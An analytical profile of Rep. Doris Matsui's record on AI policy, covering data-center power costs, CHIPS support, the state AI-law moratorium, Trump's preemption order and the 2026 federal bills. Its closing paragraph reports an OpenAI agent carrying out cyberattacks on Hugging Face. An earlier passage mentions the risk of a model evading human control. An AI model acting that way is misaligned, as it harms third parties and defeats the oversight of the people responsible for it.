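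All of this is compatible with what Matsui was asking for. A first-of-its-kind reactor needs funding as well as permits, and a grant doesn't help much if the line to carry the power takes two decades to approve. Turk wanted Congress to provide funding and speed up permitting, and so did Bhatia, who asked for quicker permits and a bigger tax credit. Schrier told Republicans they would have Democratic partners if they introduced something like the Manchin-Barrasso permitting bill from the previous Congress.

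The main conflict was over public money. Pallone said House Republicans were about to vote on a budget that would be a first step toward repealing energy tax credits. Turk estimated that ending just two of them would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year. He also said that renewables and storage would make up 93 percent of the capacity joining the grid in 2025, so repeal would hurt the sources that could be added fastest. Palmer thought renewables would be too slow because they need new transmission lines. Turk's 93 percent figure is good evidence of what developers were building, but it measures capacity, and a solar farm's average output over a year is well below its capacity. The figure doesn't show that renewables alone could run data centers around the clock.

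Matsui and Latta had worked together on grid security. Terry (2025), writing to a congressional working group as president of the National Association of State Energy Officials, urged Congress to pass their SECURE Grid Act, which he said would strengthen the grid against physical and cyber attacks.

### Her other hearings on AI and energy

The energy hearing missing from the committee's fall 2023 series took place on October 19, before the subcommittee on energy, climate and grid security, on which Matsui sat. The House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Powering America's Energy Future"* (2023) includes opening statements from Pallone and DeGette, but Matsui could still have spoken during questioning. The witnesses discussed what AI could do for the energy system, such as predicting equipment failures and sending drones to photograph storm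 damage. DeGette recalled in 2025 that many people at the time had not yet thought about how much energy AI itself would use.

The same subcommittee held a hearing titled "Powering AI" on June 4, 2024, and Miller (2024) published an unofficial text of it in *Transcript*. That text is the first place to check for anything Matsui said about data centers before 2025.

Witnesses at the full committee hearing on December 13, 2023 included Helena Fu, who directed the Energy Department's office for critical and emerging technology, and Saif Khan, a senior technology adviser at Commerce. In his written testimony, Khan (2023) described export controls on advanced chips, which Commerce had updated that October to limit access to computing power with military uses. Matsui could have asked whether those controls and the chip subsidies she backed served the same goal, but the published accounts include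 no question from her to either department. Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023) doesn't include her among the eight members it lists as calling for a national privacy standard, but that list covers only one subject. The hearing's video would show whether she spoke.

By the spring of 2026, the committee was arguing more about who would pay for power than about whether there would be enough. Data centers can raise other people's bills when a utility builds lines and plants to serve them and regulators let it recover the cost through rates that everybody pays. The data center may also have negotiated a lower price in a confidential contract. At the April 2025 hearing, Kathy Castor of Florida had introduced a Harvard Law School study questioning utilities' claims that they keep these costs separate.

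The Energy Subcommittee took up bills on the subject on April 29, 2026. Until then, Republicans had questioned whether Congress needed to act, since states usually handle such matters (E&E News' *Dems offer cautious backing for GOP data center energy push*). Members of both parties now agreed that data centers and other large users should pay their share, according to a lobbying firm's memo, Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *House Energy & Commerce Energy Subcommittee Hearing* (2026). They disagreed about whether the states could solve the problem alone. *Lawmakers agree the data center boom shouldn’t hurt ratepayers* (Portuondo, 2026) reported that they were still far from passing a law. As in 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Hearing on "AI and the Grid* (2026) has statements only from the party's leaders, Pallone and Castor, so Matsui's part in the questioning is unclear.

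In a prepared markup statement dated July 20, 2026, Matsui said nobody should pay higher energy bills because of data centers, and that tech companies were making enough money to cover the grid upgrades they need. She supported two bills on the agenda as a starting point, including the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Guthrie had said he wanted to reach the House floor.

She wanted much more than those bills offered. She said that data centers should run on clean power and that some were polluting nearby communities by running diesel and gas generators nonstop. She also wanted companies to pay for water systems, build on brownfields instead of forests or wetlands, and stop making deals "in the dead of night." She asked for a single framework for siting, building and operating data centers. A month earlier, Pallone had gone further by calling for a national moratorium (House Energy and Commerce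 Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026)). Matsui's statement doesn't mention a moratorium, and rules for siting and building data centers make sense only if companies keep building them.

Matsui's demand for clean power is the position hardest to reconcile with the Republicans'. Schmidt had told the committee that the likely path was mostly natural gas plants plus renewables, and a strict rule would exclude the gas plants. Matsui did not say whether gas power from the grid would count as clean, or how soon companies would have to comply.

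Matsui's 2026 position that data centers should pay their own way is in some tension with her 2025 support for public money to help build chip factories. Both positions make sense if chipmakers would otherwise go to Asia and data centers would be built in the United States anyway. But chip factories also use a great deal of electricity. Bhatia said that each of Micron's full-scale plants would need about 400 megawatts, and that cheap, reliable power was one of the main reasons the company chose New York and Idaho. If Congress applies the new rules to all large electricity users, not just data centers, the factories that the CHIPS Act was meant to bring back to the United States will pay some of the cost.

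## Consumer harms, state laws and a national AI framework

In 2023 Matsui looked to the White House for AI rules. By June 2025, after the change of administration, she was defending state AI laws against House Republicans who wanted to suspend them for ten years. Her basic view was still that rules help the AI industry because they give people reason to trust its products.

### President Biden's executive order

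President Biden signed his executive order on AI two weeks before the subcommittee's November 2023 hearing, and Matsui praised three parts of it in her prepared statement. The first would require developers to disclose more about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on, if the models threatened national security or the economy. The second was new guidance on authentication to protect people from AI-enabled fraud. The third was best practices and training to address algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people unfairly because of traits such as race or sex. Only the disclosure rule put a duty on AI companies.

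Matsui also said the country needed "broad, horizontal rules of the road," meaning rules for every industry, and that Congress should explore "industry specific vertical applications." Her examples of these applications were uses of AI in telecom networks, so the phrase may refer to uses of AI rather than separate rules for each industry. She did not say whether the broad rules should override state laws.

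Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress because it had never written the order into law. After that, Matsui could argue that suspending state laws would leave people with very little protection.

Matsui's subcommittee was already concerned about fraud. Two weeks after the 2023 AI hearing, Rosenworcel (2023), in *Statement of Jessica Rosenworcel*, told members that the FCC, which she chaired, was studying how AI could help block illegal robocalls and robotexts. She also asked for the power to collect the agency's robocall fines, which had passed $600 million that year. A ban on AI voice scams would have the same problem if the FCC could fine callers but not collect the fines. The recording of Rosenworcel's hearing is a good place to look for Matsui's own views on AI voice calls. At the June 2025 AI hearing, Pallone and a witness,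 rather than Matsui, brought up deepfakes.

### Her case against the moratorium

Matsui said at the June 4, 2025 hearing that the moratorium was "misguided and dangerous." She said that states act as laboratories of democracy and that Congress should learn from them. She argued that ten years was too long to stop states from identifying harms when AI was changing so fast, especially without strong federal guardrails.

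Matsui's stronger point is about federal guardrails. A pause on state laws is easier to defend if something else protects people in the meantime, and the House had passed no such protections. Pallone complained that Republicans had no national bill ready.

Matsui asked Ramzanali how the moratorium would affect innovation and the protection of millions of Americans. He said state laws targeted deepfakes and scams, and that many required transparency, which helps people find out when something has gone wrong. He argued that responsible innovators had no reason to fear such laws. (In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's transcript, he defends laws against "responsible practices," surely a mistake for "irresponsible.") He did not estimate the moratorium's effect on innovation.

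Matsui cited California as evidence, saying it had both 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and common-sense safeguards. She named no source for the figure, which looks like a count from the Forbes AI 50, an annual list of privately held companies. If so, "leading" is inaccurate, because the list excludes public companies such as Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Including the big public companies would hardly lower California's share, though, since Google and NVIDIA are both based there.

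The larger problem is that the figure isn't evidence that California's rules helped. It shows only that they had not driven the industry away by mid-2025. The state had investors, universities and engineers long before it had AI laws, and its best-known AI safety law did not exist until that September.

### The case for a single national rule

Hudson wanted AI to get the light regulation that he said had given rise to the internet. He asked Pickering about the danger of a patchwork of state laws. A company facing 50 sets of rules may have to make different versions of a chatbot, follow the strictest rules everywhere or stay out of some states. Pickering said that large technology companies have the resources to manage this and that new entrants would suffer most.

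He also argued that the government funded the nuclear and space races, but private investors fund most of the AI race and want to know what the rules will be. He saw the moratorium as a temporary pause that would give Congress time to write a national framework.

Pickering said legislators had introduced about 1,000 AI bills across the 50 states, a figure he credited to Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Most bills die, so the figure reflects legislators' interest more than the rules companies had to follow. Pickering gave better evidence when he said that Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, a Democrat and former congressman, had objected to his own state's AI law. Polis did not stand to benefit from a pause, unlike the AI companies among Pickering's members.

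Pickering then listed national frameworks that the committee had helped write, including the Cable Act of 1992, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the moratorium on internet taxes. Most of these are poor precedents for the House provision because they put federal rules in place. The tax moratorium is a much better precedent because in 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years without creating a federal tax to replace theirs. But Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016, which is a good reason to be wary of a "temporary" pause.

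Ramzanali answered with the example of the railroads, which in the late 19th century charged farmers more for short trips than they charged large companies to ship across the country. Industrialization continued after states banned this kind of price discrimination and Congress later extended similar protections to everyone through laws including the Hepburn Act, named for a former chairman of the committee.

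Ramzanali left out an 1886 Supreme Court ruling that helps Pickering's case. The Court ruled that Illinois could not regulate rates on shipments that crossed state lines, and Congress passed the first federal railroad law the next year. The Hepburn Act did not follow until 1906. State laws came first, as Ramzanali said, but Congress acted partly because states could not govern an interstate business on their own. The history supports Matsui's claim that Congress can learn from the states and her objection to removing state rules before federal ones exist. It gives less support to leaving AI to the states permanently, which Matsui has not asked for.

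### The letters to the Senate

The day after the hearing, Matsui and other California members wrote to Senate leaders. The letter, in the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui's *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (2025), is much more specific than her opening statement. It defends state laws that:

- require developers to disclose information about their training data
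- require disclosure when medical providers use AI to communicate with patients
- give performers and their families rights over digital replicas
- make employers ensure that hiring decisions made with AI comply with civil rights law
- make mental health platforms tell users that they are talking to a chatbot

The letter also criticizes the moratorium's drafting. The moratorium covered "automated decision making systems," which arguably includes any computer processing. It would also have stopped states from setting special conditions for the AI they buy themselves, such as software for public schools. The second objection is persuasive, because a state that chooses its own software carefully does not force a developer to change what it sells elsewhere.

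House Republicans had added an exception for state laws that impose criminal penalties. The letter argued that this would push states to criminalize conduct better handled by a civil fine or a court order. The letter also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and said Congress had learned from five years of state efforts to criminalize the practice. The exception weakens this example, because states could have kept enforcing the criminal parts of those laws under the moratorium.

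The letter's last argument was procedural. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that don't affect the budget. House Republicans said the moratorium was necessary for a $500 million upgrade of the Commerce Department's computer systems, but according to the letter, states can't regulate federal computers anyway.

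Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian let it stay. Matsui and three colleagues then urged Senate leaders to strike the new version, according to a release from her office. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Matsui has cited that vote ever since as a clear bipartisan rejection of the moratorium. The vote removed the provision, but fewer senators oppose preemption than voted for removal. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had led the effort to keep the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise failed.

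By November, Republicans were considering putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and Trump was preparing an executive order. Matsui led a letter to congressional leaders opposing both. The copy from the Office of Rep. Doris Matsui (2025) has 81 signatures, including hers, all from Democrats. The letter describes harms more vividly than her June statement, naming deepfakes, targeted scams and biased automated systems. It also cites reports of suicides encouraged by chatbots and names Adam Raine, who was 16.

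The letter's model law is SB 53, which California had just enacted to set transparency and safety requirements for the largest AI companies. The letter notes that Anthropic endorsed the law and that OpenAI and Meta praised it. Their support is useful evidence against the claim that state rules and innovation can't coexist. But OpenAI praised the law as a path toward "harmonization with the federal government," which is close to what Pickering wanted.

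The polling in the letter has a similar weakness. Gallup found that 80 percent of American adults, and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, but they might be just as happy with federal rules as with state ones.

### The December 2025 order and the GUARDRAILS Act

Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. According to MeriTalk, it directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In her office's *Matsui Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), Matsui called this "illegal federal coercion, plain and simple" and a gift to big tech. She argued that Congress had rejected the policy and approved the broadband money for communities that needed it.

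She and her allies often call the order a moratorium, but it works differently from the one in H.R. 1. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or a state gave in. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Even without a court victory for the administration, a state could still stop enforcing its law to avoid risking its funding.

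Matsui helped lead the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARDRAILS Act* (2026), a bill to undo the order. The bill provides that the order "shall have no force or effect" and bars federal spending to carry it out. Despite its name, it contains no AI safety rules, and it would not stop a later Congress from overriding state laws.

Don Beyer of Virginia introduced the bill on March 20, 2026, with Matsui among 33 original cosponsors. Every original House sponsor was a Democrat, as were the six senators whom the Office of Sen. Brian Schatz named as backers of the Senate version. The release title reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, *Matsui and Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump Administration's AI Moratorium*, is therefore wrong to call the sponsors bipartisan. Matsui's position did have bipartisan support outside this bill, since Republican governors and state officials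 had opposed the 2025 moratorium.

### The 2026 federal bills

Matsui's argument had always relied partly on the lack of a federal alternative. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had signed Matsui's November letter, released a draft of one. Their Great American AI Act would override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

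In return, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

Most of the laws that Matsui defended in June 2025 concern the use of AI, so they would probably survive the bill. California's training-data law would not, according to a document from Trahan's office. It describes the bill as one that would "federalize" frontier safety laws like SB 53 but still let state attorneys general enforce the standards. Critics expected the bill to override more state laws. The ACLU said it could block state privacy and antidiscrimination protections, and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn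 a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

Democrats split over the draft. Scott Peters, a California Democrat on Matsui's subcommittee, called it an encouraging first step in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*. But the three leaders of a House Democratic AI panel, including Matsui's frequent ally Ted Lieu, said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). Republicans were also divided. In Obernolte's release, Erin Houchin warned that 50 different state laws could put the country behind China. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, preferred to wait for a bill from Guthrie's committee, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

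Matsui does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft, and her earlier statements are consistent with either supporting or opposing it. She has said repeatedly that states should not lose their laws without meaningful federal protections, and her November letter praised SB 53 for leaving room to align with a future national standard. She could therefore accept a strong federal law that replaces some state rules, but she could also decide that this draft offers too little protection or that three years is too long.

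In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with independent audits and mandatory reports of serious incidents. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), this bill, too, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

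### What Matsui means by safety

In April 2025 Matsui called AI critical for "the future of humanity at large" at a hearing where she talked about chips, research and energy, not extinction. When she discusses safety, she usually means protecting people from fraud, discrimination, deepfakes and harmful chatbots. In July 2026 she added the security of AI in communications networks and other critical systems to these concerns.

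In her opening statements on AI from 2023 and 2025, her letters to congressional leaders and her response to Trump's order, Matsui doesn't mention AI helping someone build a biological weapon or loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. She may have raised these dangers in questioning at other hearings.

But she has supported measures that deal with them. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. Her November letter describes the law only as a set of basic transparency and safety requirements. Biden's order, which she also praised, required disclosures about models that could threaten national security.

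Some of Matsui's closest allies on state laws have gone further than she has. On September 16, 2026, Beyer, Lieu and Sara Jacobs, who had all led the GUARDRAILS Act with her, joined seven other members in asking House leaders to act on AI before "true catastrophes occur." They wrote after an OpenAI agent carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). Matsui did not sign, but this is weak evidence that she disagreed, because only ten members signed and she had called for rigorous testing and clear accountability for AI failures two months earlier.
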